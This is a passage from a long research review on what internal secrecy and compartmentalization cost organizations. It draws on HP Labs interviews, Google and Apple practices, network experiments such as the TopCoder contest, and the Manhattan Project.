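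Companies whose inventors collaborated more across locations published more papers with universities. Polidoro and his co-authors explain this by a "knowledge protection effect". Academics want to publish, so working with them can reveal a company's ideas to its competitors. If the company has spread its knowledge across several laboratories, a competitor who learns what one of them is doing still knows only part of it, so the company can publish more with less risk.

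Simple arithmetic shows when this could work. Suppose a drug depends on three pieces of knowledge, and each laboratory involved has a 10 percent chance of leaking everything it knows.

| Who knows what | Chance that a competitor gets all three pieces |
|---|---|
| One laboratory knows all three pieces | 10% |
| Three laboratories know one piece each | 0.1% |
| Three laboratories know all three pieces | 27% |

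If leaks are independent, the secret gets out with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 in the second row, where all three laboratories must leak, and 1 − 0.9^3 = 0.271 in the third, where one leak is enough. Collaboration could therefore make the secret a hundred times less likely to get out than in a single laboratory, or nearly three times more likely, depending on how much the partners learn about each other's work. Patents show who worked together but not what each of them knew, so we can't use them to determine which of these situations the drug companies were in.

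Collaboration might also protect knowledge because an inventor who relies on colleagues at two other sites is less useful to a competitor who hires only that inventor. Similarly, the watchmaker's employees gained nothing by stealing the technique if they had to leave alone.

The study doesn't establish that either kind of protection occurred, because it counted joint papers rather than leaks. Companies with many collaborating inventors may publish more with universities because they do more basic science, or because they hire people who like working with others. A better test would be whether competitors use less of a company's knowledge when its inventors collaborate more. For example, researchers could check whether competitors cite the company's work less often in later patents and gain less from hiring its inventors.

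The idea has some other support. Venturini and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that companies can counter the threat of imitation by relying more on internal flows of knowledge. Their own results suggest that this works less well when knowledge leaks through people. A competitor who reads a joint paper gets only what the paper contains, but one who hires a scientist from the project may get what that scientist picked up from colleagues in every laboratory involved. Closer collaboration gives the scientist more to pick up. Spreading knowledge across laboratories also works only if the secret can be split. A competitor doesn't need the other laboratories' knowledge if one researcher can explain the whole trick in a few minutes.

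## What do people inside secretive companies report?

Employees complain that secrecy rules cause delays and show a lack of trust, although some say the rules help people concentrate. The evidence consists of a few interviews, a survey of about a hundred people, and journalists' reporting on Apple and Google, and none of it measures how much the employees produced.

### Five interviews at HP Labs

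Karen Elliot, Andrea Patacconi, Joseph Swierzbinski and Julian Williams published *Knowledge protection in firms*, the HP Labs study, in the *European Management Review* in April 2019. They had access to more than 60 engineers, researchers and managers at one site and interviewed five people: the laboratory's director, a senior research manager, two research engineers, and a former researcher who linked the laboratory to another HP business. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes.

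The director said HP Labs had decided several years earlier to keep as much information as possible open to its own employees, so that groups could pick up ideas from each other. It judged that "the upside in doing that outweighs the risk".

The exceptions mostly concerned other people's secrets. HP Labs kept government material off its internal network, on computers with no outside connection, and destroyed the material as soon as possible. Staff guarded clients' information more closely than technical findings, which surprised Elliot and colleagues. The staff didn't expect other leading technology companies to spy on them, and few businesses had the infrastructure to exploit the research. HP Labs is therefore a mild case of secrecy, and people in a stricter laboratory might have more complaints or different ones.

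The senior research manager gave the clearest example of a drawback of secrecy. A software project had to give its developers and testers the *source code*, a program's human-readable text, which would let a thief understand and copy the product. HP Labs put identifying tags in the copies to trace a leaked version to the few people who might have leaked it. Several interviewees found the method effective, but tagging the copies delayed their distribution, and the project took longer to finish.

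Conflicting rules caused delays and extra work in a project between HP and researchers in a developing country. The rules there required people to encrypt electronic messages, while HP's auditing rules led its staff to send them as plain text. In what may have been the same project, an engineer relied on a central web portal that couldn't send notifications because they would have broken a rule about plain-text email, so the engineer had to keep checking it manually for changes.

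Distance made such problems worse, because someone on site who lacked access to a file could ask a colleague for the approved way to get it. The engineer who had struggled with the portal also described telling HP colleagues things they weren't supposed to know, to prevent a serious mistake. But there was information "which you can never reveal" to outsiders. HP's internal rules probably did less damage because staff sometimes broke them.

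Elliot and colleagues had expected to hear that restrictions led to worse decisions or less creativity, but staff complained more often of delay. These complaints don't show which harm is greater, because engineers notice when they have to wait for tagged code but can't complain about a useful idea from another team if they never hear of it. The researchers also graded the burden of protecting information as negligible or significant, and in most cases judged it by how long a task took, which is a better way to detect delay than lost ideas.

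### How much delay is too much

Delay matters because secrecy is supposed to protect lead time. Suppose a laboratory is 12 months ahead of its rival and has a 20 percent chance of losing the whole lead to theft. Its expected lead is 0.8 × 12, or 9.6 months. A security rule halves the risk to 10 percent but also delays the work.

| Delay caused by the rule | Expected lead |
|---|---|
| No rule | 9.6 months |
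| None | 10.8 months |
| 1 month | 9.9 months |
| 2 months | 9.0 months |

The rule is worth having if it delays the work by less than about 1.3 months. If the laboratory were only 6 months ahead, the limit would be about three weeks. A laboratory in a close race can therefore accept less delay, even though it may worry more about theft.

The table is calculated for a one-time delay. If the rules permanently slow the laboratory by 10 percent while an equally capable rival works at full speed, the laboratory does 10.8 months' work each year and loses 1.2 months of its lead. After ten years the 12-month lead is gone, even without any theft.

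Apple, under pressure from competitors in AI, began to let its AI researchers publish in 2016. Elliot and colleagues suggest that this may have been because delays were becoming more harmful to the company. Another possible explanation is that Apple had trouble hiring AI researchers.

### Rules and the sense of duty

Secrecy rules can also change how employees feel about keeping secrets. Hannah (2005), in *Should I Keep a Secret?*, used survey interviews with 111 employees of two high-technology organizations to compare access restrictions with handling procedures. Employees who were more familiar with the access restrictions felt less obliged to protect trade secrets, while those more familiar with the handling procedures felt more obliged. Both relationships varied with how much employees thought their employer enforced the rules.

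One plausible explanation is that employees take a locked door as a sign of distrust, while instructions for marking and storing a document go to people the company has already trusted with it.

If that is right, compartments may cause some of the leaks they are meant to prevent. In the earlier example of a 100-person laboratory, splitting the staff into two sealed teams lowers the expected share of secrets leaked from 39 to 22 percent. If resentment doubled each person's chance of leaking, the share would return to 39 percent. With ten sealed teams, each person's chance of leaking would have to rise almost tenfold, to 4.9 percent, before the laboratory lost as much as it would with no compartments.

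However, Hannah measured employees' sense of duty rather than leaks, and a weaker sense of duty may rarely lead to a leak. The survey also can't show that the restrictions weakened employees' sense of duty. Employees who know the access rules best may be those who run into them most often, and they may also resent their employer for other reasons.

Robertson, Hannah and Lautsch (2015), in *The secret to protecting trade secrets*, argue that companies need a "positive secrecy climate", in which employees value keeping secrets and see it as part of their job. According to strategy+business, they advise managers to explain the rules often, reward people who follow them, tell staff when someone is punished for breaking them, and set a good example. They base this advice on earlier research and did not test whether companies that follow it have fewer leaks.

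HP Labs seems to have had such a climate. All five interviewees said shared norms were the main protection, and staff learned them through training and mentoring. Staff also knew that after a serious breach they could lose their jobs and their chances at similar companies.

A strong secrecy climate may still hinder research. One advantage of publicizing punishments, according to strategy+business, is that it gives employees an excuse to refuse colleagues who press for details. But if a colleague needed those details to solve a problem, the refusal does the same harm whether it comes from a formal rule or habit.

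Some people also like being trusted with secrets. *Secrets at work* (Slepian et al., 2024) studied employees who keep organizational secrets. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the study found harms, but also feelings of privilege and status that can make work more meaningful. People inside a compartment may therefore think better of it than people shut out of it, so survey results could depend on which group researchers ask.

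### Google's open network

Google's internal network, Moma, gave employees information on nearly every upcoming product, according to two former executives quoted by Elliot and colleagues. *With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise* (Gallagher and Bergen, 2019) reports that staff could also read brainstorming notes, candid project evaluations and business plans, though not users' data. A programmer on Google's search engine could look through the Google Maps code and copy a piece that fixed a bug. One former engineer called this way of working "an integral part of what got Google to where it is now".

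In November 2019 Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told staff that a company of over 100,000 people had outgrown this policy. An engineering manager replied that need-to-know "denies us a form of trust and respect" that motivated people to work there. Some programmers built a tool that let colleagues send Walker an automatic email whenever they opened a document.

Uncertainty about the rule may have affected research more than the rule itself. Some employees told Gallagher and Bergen that they were now afraid to open other teams' documents in case Google disciplined them later. Google called the fear unfounded and said it had never intended to stop staff from sharing technical knowledge. But in BuzzFeed News's *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees*, employees said that need-to-know documents weren't always labeled and that opening one without permission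 could get them fired. Cautious employees who can't tell which documents are off limits will also avoid many that they are allowed to open.

These complaints came during a long conflict over Google's work for the Pentagon and on a censored search engine for China. Critics of those projects had used the open files to investigate them, so some of the anger about the new rule was probably anger about the projects. Gallagher and Bergen spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees, who may not have been typical. Nobody measured whether teams worked more slowly afterwards.

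### What Levandowski took

The case of Anthony Levandowski may look like a harm caused by Google's openness. He was a manager in its self-driving car project and left in 2016 to start a truck company that Uber soon bought. In *A note on our lawsuit against Otto and Uber* (2017), Waymo, as the project was by then called, alleged that he had installed special software to reach its design server, downloaded 14,000 files, and then wiped his laptop.

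The value of those files is unclear. Sasha Zbrozek, the engineer who designed the server, told a lawyer in 2016 that the data was "low-value enough" that the company had considered storing it elsewhere (Rosenblatt and Bergen, 2017, *Alarm didn't ring at Waymo before Uber was sued for theft*). But at the trial he testified that there was clearly "a lot of value there", Courthouse News reported. Uber said that six of the nine trade secrets at issue weren't in the files, according to Fortune (2017).

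Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one of 33 criminal charges, and prosecutors dropped the rest. In *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, the U.S. Attorney's Office describes the document involved as an internal record of the project's weekly updates, which he had downloaded from a company Google Drive. He admitted that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million. The judge called his offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen".

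Stricter rules might have prevented part of this. Zbrozek noted that Levandowski did no direct technical work at that level, so a need-to-know rule could have kept him off the design server. He would probably still have had access to the weekly updates, because a manager of the project would need to see them. Google's policy of opening files to the whole company probably made little difference to his theft of the updates, because they came from his own project.

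Closer monitoring might have caught him sooner. HP Labs was willing to share information openly as long as it could check who had looked at it, whereas Zbrozek testified that he didn't know whether anyone at Waymo monitored log-ins to the server. But monitoring can disturb ordinary work. Engineers routinely downloaded the whole collection of files, and Zbrozek told the company's lawyers that their investigation "has a chilling effect on being a hardware engineer".

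### Apple's closed rooms

Apple kept projects secret even from its own employees. *This is how Apple keeps the secrets* (Lashinsky, 2012), an excerpt from Lashinsky's book on the company, describes how carpenters would arrive in an office building to put up walls and frost the windows for a new project. Employees who weren't on the project found that their badges no longer opened certain doors. Some recruits accepted jobs without knowing what they would work on. Apple also kept teams apart, and they sometimes competed with each other without knowing it.

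Apple employees had to make sure everyone in a meeting was "disclosed", meaning Apple had let them in on the secret, before discussing it. In the Stanford eCorner talk *Keeping Company Secrets* (2012), Lashinsky described how awkward it was to find out who was disclosed without mentioning the topic. Fairly senior engineers who worked on the iPhone's hardware told him they had no idea what its user interface would look like until the day Apple announced the phone.

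Lashinsky also reports that employees who can't follow other teams' projects have more time for their own and know too little to play much office politics. Secrecy could therefore speed up some work, particularly when a team already knows what it has to build. But these employees, like the engineers at HP Labs, might not have noticed what they were missing.

The people Lashinsky interviewed had all chosen to work at Apple or with it. People who can't stand secrecy rules are less likely to apply or to stay, so these accounts may understate how much the rules would bother researchers elsewhere. But former employees with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a journalist. One former employee recalled nightmares after Steve Jobs threatened to prosecute anyone who leaked from a company meeting.

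Apple's reasons for secrecy also differed from those of most research laboratories. Its security staff told recruits that keeping a product secret until launch brought publicity worth millions of dollars. Customers who knew about the next model might also put off buying the current one. These secrets last only until the launch, when the hardware engineers can see the interface like everyone else. A laboratory that wants to protect a research method for years may have to keep its teams apart for as long.

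Apple's strict internal secrecy may not have stopped departing employees from taking its secrets. MacDailyNews' *Apple alleges OpenAI stole at least 481 trade secrets in talent raid* (2026) covers an accusation that has yet to be proved. Mendes (2026), in *Apple’s secrecy efforts partly undermined by lax work iCloud policy*, summarizes a report that Apple encouraged employees to mix personal and work accounts on iCloud, its online storage service, which let some former employees open confidential files long after they had left. A company can accept all the drawbacks of keeping its teams apart and still lose secrets through an ordinary gap in its computer security.

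### Why Apple's success doesn't settle the question

Lashinsky called Apple the most successful company in the world, but its secrecy could still have done considerable harm. Its designers, its brand or Jobs's judgment may have more than made up for any time the rules wasted. If secrecy made every product 10 percent late, a company with popular enough products would still make enormous profits. To measure the harm, we would need to know how Apple would have done with more open teams.

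Strict internal secrecy isn't necessary for success in technology, since Google grew into one of Apple's main rivals with nearly the opposite policy. The comparison can't show which policy is better, because the two companies make different things. Google's programmers could reuse each other's code, while much of Apple's secrecy served product launches.

Apple's failures are just as hard to interpret. The company delayed a spring 2025 upgrade to its voice assistant, Siri, after internal tests showed high error rates. Secrecy between teams might have contributed, but The Decoder cites reports of poor leadership and long-running tensions between the software team and the AI group. Teams that don't get along may share little even when no rule forbids it.

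## How much does contact between teams matter, and when does separation help?

Contact between teams helped in most of the studies that varied it, but a group whose members copy each other too early can do better with less contact. Some researchers changed who talked to whom or when people could see each other's work, and others studied events that did so, such as the pandemic. None of these studies tested the secrecy rules of a working organization, although one contest kept some participants from seeing each other's code, so the results only suggest what harm compartmentalization might do. It could do more harm than the separation in these studies, where most people could still phone or visit each other. It could do less if staff ignore the rules, as some did at HP Labs.

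### Advice between colleagues

For *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (2020), Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues ran a field experiment in a sales company. They encouraged some randomly matched pairs of employees to discuss their sales techniques in short, structured meetings. They offered other pairs a reward for raising their joint sales, and gave a third set both the meetings and the reward.

Sandvik and colleagues found that sales rose by more than 15 percent on average among employees who had the meetings, and that the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Employees whose partners were strong sellers gained the most. The reward alone raised sales only during the experiment, and adding it to the meetings made little difference.

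These employees had presumably been free to ask each other for advice before, yet many evidently hadn't. If colleagues rarely talk anyway, a rule against talking may do little harm at first, but it also prevents managers from improving results by arranging conversations. A rule against these meetings would have cost the company 0.15/1.15, or about 13 percent, of the sales the employees could have made.

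The figure may not carry over to research. A salesperson can try a colleague's technique on the next customer and soon see whether it works, but a researcher may need months to find out whether a suggestion was useful.

### Which contacts disappear first

Yang, Holtz and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, studied Microsoft's shift to remote work in early 2020, using data on the emails, calendars, messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 US employees over six months. The pandemic also closed schools and raised stress, which could have changed how people communicated wherever they worked. Because some employees had worked from home before the pandemic, Yang and colleagues could separate the effect of company-wide remote work from the pandemic's other effects.

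Yang and colleagues found that remote work made the network of contacts more static and left fewer links between distant parts of the company. Employees also talked less in real time and relied more on messages that people can answer later.

The Microsoft data show that links between teams are fragile even when nobody forbids them. People on the same team have shared tasks that keep them in touch, while contact between teams probably depends more on meeting by chance. Compartments remove links between teams on purpose. In the example of 100 researchers in ten sealed teams, they cut off 91 percent of all pairs. The Microsoft data can't show how much the lost links mattered, because the study measured communication rather than the quality of anyone's work.

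### Laboratories that had to move

Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used laboratory moves on the Jussieu university campus in Paris to study how distance affects collaboration. Builders had used asbestos throughout the campus, and France banned it in public buildings after a 1996 report on its cancer risks. From 1997, a separate agency relocated the laboratories in five waves over 17 years.

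Researchers who want to work together usually try to get nearby rooms, so simply comparing neighbors with non-neighbors would exaggerate the benefit of being close. Laboratories at Jussieu often had to move at short notice and had little say in where they went. Catalini used 39,527 publications to compare how often the same two laboratories worked together before and after a move. The moves brought 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248.

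Sharing a building made two laboratories about 3.5 times as likely to publish together in a given year. Only 0.4 percent of all pairs did so in any year, so the increase was about 1.5 percentage points. The increase took at least two years to appear. Most of it came from pairs that had worked on different topics, which suggests that the new neighbors hadn't known what they had in common.

Even a brief meeting can make scientists more likely to collaborate. In an experiment that Catalini cites, researchers randomly put scientists from one university in the same room for a 90-minute session to share information. This made them 75 percent more likely to apply for a grant together.

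Separation had no statistically significant effect on how often former neighbors collaborated, but the data can't rule out a large effect. One of Catalini's estimates corresponds to about a third fewer joint papers, with a margin of error from two-thirds fewer to almost a fifth more.

The effect on quality was clearer. Pairs that came to share a building were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter, and separation had the opposite effect. Neighbors may also have published more rarely cited papers, perhaps because it is easier to start a minor project with someone down the hall.

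Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, argues that proximity matters much more for forming a working relationship than for continuing one. If so, the harm from new compartments may start small and grow as staff turn over. Employees who already know each other will at least know which colleagues to seek permission to talk to, while people hired afterwards will never form those links. A study of the first year would then miss most of the harm.

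But old collaborators in different compartments could also lose more than the Paris laboratories did. A chemist who moved across the campus could still call a former neighbor about a failed experiment, while need-to-know rules would forbid that call between compartments.

### A contest with open and closed groups

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, compared openness and secrecy more directly, in a two-week contest on the programming platform TopCoder. Harvard Medical School provided the problem, which was to write an algorithm to annotate many genetic sequences quickly and accurately on an ordinary computer. An automatic system scored each submission, so participants could improve their code by trial and error.

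A total of 733 people signed up. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by past performance, took them three at a time, and randomly sent one of the three to each of three groups. The groups therefore had nearly equal skills but different rules:

- In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. Participants who discussed the problem elsewhere faced disqualification.
- In the open group, everyone could see each piece of code as soon as someone submitted it.
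- The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

Each group competed for $1,000 a week. In the closed group the five best solutions won all the money. In the open group they won half, and the other half went to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

| | Closed group | Mixed group | Open group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
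| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the edge of the top tenth | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and those who did submitted code about three times each and reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with seven times and 14.1 hours in the closed group. Boudreau and Lakhani had predicted this, because people have less reason to work hard on something that competitors can copy. The number of submissions may exaggerate the difference in effort, though. Someone who can read other people's results has less need to test an idea, and may hold back code to keep it from competitors.

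Yet the open group found a much better solution with less work. If the 60 percent of participants who reported their hours were typical, the open group spent about 330 hours in total and the closed group about 650. Almost everyone who submitted code in the open group read other people's code first, opening 34 submissions each on average. Their scores tended to rise together as they built on the leading solutions, while scores in the closed group rose and fell independently.

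The typical participant did not benefit, since the median score was slightly lower in the open group than in the closed one. An organization that needs a single excellent algorithm would choose the open group's results, but an organization that needs a decent algorithm from every participant might prefer the mixed group's.

### Did openness narrow the search?

Three experts classified every solution by which of ten basic techniques it combined. The open group tried 19 combinations and the closed group tried 27. The open group's submissions were also more concentrated on a few combinations. Boudreau and Lakhani conclude that seeing each other's work led people to converge.

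Part of the difference must come from the number of submissions. The open group tried a new approach about once every five submissions, and the closed group about once every twelve. If people in the open group had submitted as often as those in the closed group, they might have tried just as many approaches.

Boudreau and Lakhani also rated each approach by the best score anyone achieved with it, and found that every submission in the open group used an approach rated above the median. This suggests that its members quickly dropped unpromising ideas. But the measure favors the open group, because its members improved each other's code, which raised the best scores of the approaches they used.

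Each set of rules had only one trial. A lucky idea early in the contest would have helped the whole open group, but only its inventor in the closed one. The mixed group's results fell between those of the other two on most measures, which makes pure luck less likely. Boudreau and Lakhani still warn against concluding that openness generally produces better solutions. They put more weight on their finding that openness made it easier to build on others' work but gave people less reason to contribute.

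That trade-off may be milder inside a company. Salaried researchers don't lose a prize when a colleague improves their code, so openness should discourage them less, unless they compete for promotion or credit. The closed group also had an advantage over a sealed team, because its members could see each other's scores. Someone with a score of 30 who sees a competitor reach 70 knows that a better approach exists. A sealed team without that information may keep refining a poor method.

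### How copying can lead a group to a poor solution

The open group happened to converge on a very good solution, but copying can also lead a group to settle for a mediocre one. Researchers who simulate this often represent possible solutions as points on a hilly map, where height stands for quality. People who improve their solution step by step climb the nearest hill and get stuck at the top, even if another hill is higher. A group that starts from many points climbs many hills, but if all its members can see each other's solutions, they may all copy whoever is highest at the moment and leave the other hills unexplored.

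Lazer and Friedman's 2007 simulations compared groups in which everyone could see everyone else with groups in which each member saw only a few neighbors. The fully connected groups did worse in the long run, according to *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016). Simulations by Fang, Lee and Schilling point the same way. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Lee and Schilling, 2006) adapts James March's well-known model of how organizations learn so that simulated employees learn directly from each other. Fang, Lee and Schilling's 2010 article on isolated subgroups is one of several theoretical works suggesting that slower communication preserves variety.

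Trying a variety of approaches can greatly improve the chance of success. Suppose a laboratory has ten teams and ten possible approaches to a problem, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If each team tries a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. If the teams talk from the start and settle on the three approaches that look best early on, the chance is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27 percent. Talking would have to raise each approach's chance of success from 10 to almost 30 percent to make up for the lost variety.

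This assumes that the separate teams choose different approaches. If each team picks one at random without knowing the others' choices, they will cover only 6.5 of the ten on average, and the chance that any succeeds falls to about 49 percent. Real teams would probably overlap more, since people with similar training tend to find the same ideas attractive. A director who knows what every team is doing can prevent this overlap, at some risk to security.

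There is some evidence that separation preserves variety in real research. Catalini found that laboratories in Paris cited increasingly similar literature after coming to share a building, and less similar literature after moving apart. Catalini suggests that separated laboratories may later have more original ideas to combine, but they would have to meet again to do so.

### An experiment in which less contact helped

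Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested the theory with 180 data scientists, who had to choose which variables to include in a statistical model. In one trial they predicted a large company's weekly sales using any of 14 variables, which gave 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, they could add or remove one variable, or copy someone else's whole model.

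Brackbill and Centola ran eight trials, each with two groups working on the same problem from the same starting points. In one group, participants could see the group's four best models. In the other, they could see only the models of four neighbors, though good models could still spread from neighbor to neighbor.

After one round, the average model in the well-connected groups was 69 percent better than in the less connected groups, because 64 percent of the well-connected members had immediately copied the best one available. But the less connected groups tried 36 percent more models in total, and their best model was eventually better in all eight trials. If connections made no difference, the chance that the same type of group would have the better model in all eight would be only 2 × (1/2)^8, or 0.8 percent. Only the less connected groups found the best possible model, which they did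 in four trials.

The less-connected groups won, although members of both kinds of group chose to experiment equally often. In the well-connected groups, people were mostly making small changes to the same model.

The result is less favorable to secrecy than it may seem, because the less connected groups still shared everything, but with a delay. Their ten members formed a ring, each connected to the two nearest people on either side, so a model could reach everyone in three steps. By the end, 84 percent of the people in these groups had a better model than the best one in the matching well-connected group. Most of them could hardly have got one that good if the people who found good models had kept them secret.

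### Why another experiment favored more contact

In 2012, Mason and Watts reported the opposite result. People in their experiment worked in one of eight networks, and the networks that spread information faster did better, as Barkoczi and Galesic note.

One possible explanation is that people in the two experiments differed in how they chose whom to copy. Barkoczi and Galesic simulated ten networks and found that either fast or slow networks could perform better, depending on the rule people used for copying. If everyone immediately copies the best solution they can see, a group in a fast network soon settles on a single solution, but if people wait until several colleagues use a solution, variety can last longer even in a fast network.

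In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) offer another explanation, that people also collaborate rather than only copy. They simulated groups of 16 problem solvers with different skills, each of which revealed some improvements that the other skills didn't. Copying meant adopting a neighbor's solution, while collaborating meant keeping one's own solution and using the neighbor's skill to improve it.

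When the simulated people only copied, a fully connected group did worse than a line, where each person had at most two neighbors. On difficult problems, the connected copiers' best solution was even worse than the best found by people working alone. When people only collaborated, the connected group did better than the line. Akçakır and colleagues generated the difficult problems with Mason and Watts's own method, which produces a grid with one main peak among many smaller ones. In their model, therefore, changing how people used their contacts was enough to reverse the result, even with the same problem.

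Akçakır and colleagues infer that Mason and Watts's participants collaborated because the fast networks won, but this doesn't prove it. They suggest an experiment that would limit people to copying, to see whether slower communication then helps. Brackbill and Centola's data scientists worked under nearly that restriction. They could copy a model but couldn't discuss or combine models, and slower communication helped. The TopCoder contest also fits, since participants in the open group could read each other's code and use parts of it in their own.

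The rules of Brackbill and Centola's experiment may have made copying unusually harmful. The system automatically undid any change that made a model worse, so participants couldn't accept a temporary setback to reach something better, as a researcher might while rebuilding a method. But when Brackbill and Centola ran simulations in which people sometimes moved to worse solutions, the overall pattern stayed the same.

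Contact can also help with one part of a problem and hinder another. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) had people solve a complex problem in 16-person networks. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, people gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories to explain it. A sealed team is a tight cluster, so its members may collect evidence well but agree too soon on what it means, with no outsider to suggest another explanation.

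### When separation is cheap

A laboratory loses little by separating teams that have similar skills. In the model by Akçakır and colleagues, collaboration helps only if a colleague can see an improvement that you can't. The Paris evidence also suggests that people from different fields gain most from meeting. Two teams of specialists in the same method can probably work apart with little loss, while separating the people who design an instrument from those who analyze its data cuts off more useful conversations. Theranos separated its teams in the more harmful way, by having those with different functions report separately to Elizabeth Holmes.

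Separation also does less harm when a team can check its own work. The contest participants got a score for every attempt, so they didn't need a colleague to tell them whether it had worked. The engineers who designed MEI's heart monitor had no score to check against, and manufacturing staff or customers might have spotted its faults earlier.

The value of contact also depends on how much the laboratory already knows about the best approach. Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that sharing unfinished work suits problems where the best approach is well known and mainly needs improving. Independent attempts are more valuable when nobody knows which approach will work and the best one may look poor at first. The laboratory must also have the resources for them. Making ten separate attempts is a reasonable way to choose a statistical model, but few laboratories could afford to build ten particle accelerators.

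Even where variety is valuable, a laboratory can get it without secrecy. A manager can assign teams to different approaches and let them talk, as long as no team abandons its own approach too early. Brackbill and Centola suggest rewarding people for keeping different solutions, including inferior ones, or holding fewer meetings and using smaller groups. In the simulations by Akçakır and colleagues, connected groups did best when their members collaborated first and copied only later.

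Need-to-know rules can easily block the kind of contact that helped most in the simulations while allowing the kind that reduced variety. A manager may give another team a finished method that the team needs for its task, but withhold the failed attempts and reasoning behind it. The second team can then copy the method but can't ask its inventors for help with a different one.

### Why temporary separation differs from permanent secrecy

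Teams that work separately for a few months can still share what they find. If they never share it, the organization may fund a discovery that most of its staff can't use. This table continues the example of ten teams whose approaches each have a 10 percent chance of success.

| Arrangement | Chance that any team succeeds | Expected share of teams that can use the successful method |
|---|---|---|
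| Teams share from the start and settle on three approaches | 27% | 27% |
| Teams try ten approaches separately, then share | 65% | 65% |
| Teams try ten approaches separately and never share | 65% | 10% |

Permanent secrecy preserves the variety but loses most of the benefit. This may not matter to a laboratory that needs only one working design, provided someone in charge can recognize it. But if the discovery is a general technique that would speed up every team, permanent secrecy gives the worst result of the three.

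The mixed group in the TopCoder contest was a small test of separating first and sharing later, because its members could not read other people's code until the second week. It had by far the highest median score, but its best solution scored 83, compared with 100 in the open group. Waiting a week may have been too long in a two-week contest, since the open group did four-fifths of its reading of other people's code in the first week.

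The argument for variety therefore suggests that teams should wait to share their approaches until they have tested them properly. The opposite timing is better for security, because a working method is worth much more to a thief than an untested idea. But other teams also gain most from a method once it works. A laboratory that opens its compartments at that point gives up most of their protection, unless it relies on a guarded outer boundary, as Los Alamos did when it let its scientists talk freely inside the fence.

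## What did secrecy cost weapons laboratories?

Secrecy delayed some work at weapons laboratories and in one case endangered a plant, but nobody has measured the total harm. Most of the evidence comes from scientists' memories and expert committees. The only detailed audit covers a 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos, which had as much to do with safety as with secrecy.

### Why General Groves kept people apart

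General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and strictly compartmentalized its work. Physicists in Chicago studied the chain reaction, plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. Most people knew only what their own task required, so a spy at one plant could not have revealed the whole plan. Groves also believed this sped up the project, because people who knew nothing about other tasks would concentrate on their own.

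Many scientists thought secrecy slowed them down. The physicist Edward Condon came to Los Alamos in 1943 as deputy to its director, Robert Oppenheimer, and resigned within weeks, largely because of the security rules. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, cites recorded interviews in which other scientists express displeasure with General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. According to Goldberg, Groves understood that the scientists' work was crucial but saw it as only one of many things the project needed to succeed.

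Differences in people's work may explain much of the quarrel over need-to-know. An operator at a uranium plant can turn a dial correctly without knowing what the uranium is for, but a physicist trying to invent something doesn't know in advance which facts will be useful. The rule may therefore have hindered the project's scientists a great deal but most of its employees very little. We also hear far more from the scientists than from the operators, which could make the rule look worse than it was for the project as a whole.

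### Free discussion behind a fence

Los Alamos was the main exception, because its scientists could discuss the whole problem with each other inside the site. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls Robert Serber explaining everything that physicists at Berkeley had worked out about the bomb. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, tested his ideas by arguing with Feynman, who had only just received his doctorate. Niels Bohr, one of the most famous physicists alive, later did the same, because Feynman was the only person who would tell him when an idea was crazy. Under strict need-to-know rules, neither Bethe nor Bohr would have had a reason to talk to someone so junior.

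Feynman also describes how useful a visitor from another site could be. Before Los Alamos opened, his boss at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn what each group there was working on. One group had spent three months on a problem, and solved it half an hour after Feynman suggested a different method. This was one lucky success among many conversations, and we have only Feynman's word for it. He also had permission to visit, so the project's compartments were not completely sealed.

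The freedom inside Los Alamos depended on a guarded outer boundary. Censors read the staff's mail. They returned one of Feynman's letters because the decimal form of 1/243 looked like a code, and they removed a shopping list from one of his wife's letters for the same reason. This censorship probably did little harm to the research. But security was weaker than it looked. Workmen had cut a hole in the fence to save themselves the walk to the gate, and Feynman could pull secret documents out through the bottom of the padlocked wooden cabinets where the scientists kept them.

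Inconvenient rules sometimes made secrets easier to steal. After the war, Los Alamos kept its documents in a well-guarded vault. A colleague of Feynman's who was deciding which of them to declassify grew tired of going there, so he kept copies of them all in nine filing cabinets at his office. Feynman, who was visiting, opened the cabinets by guessing that the combination was 27-18-28, the first digits of the mathematical constant e.

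### The computing group that sped up

In April 1944 Los Alamos received a set of IBM punched-card machines, which it used to simulate how conventional explosives would compress the core of a bomb. IBM could not send anyone to set them up because it did not know where the machines were going. Feynman and two colleagues assembled them, and an IBM technician whom the army had drafted arrived three days later. The first calculation began within a week, so this restriction caused little delay.

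Keeping the project secret from the machines' operators may have done much more harm. Many were technically gifted young soldiers, and according to Feynman nobody told them what the numbers meant. They finished only three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got special permission for Feynman to explain the project to them. They began to work at night and invent better methods, and they finished nine problems in three months.

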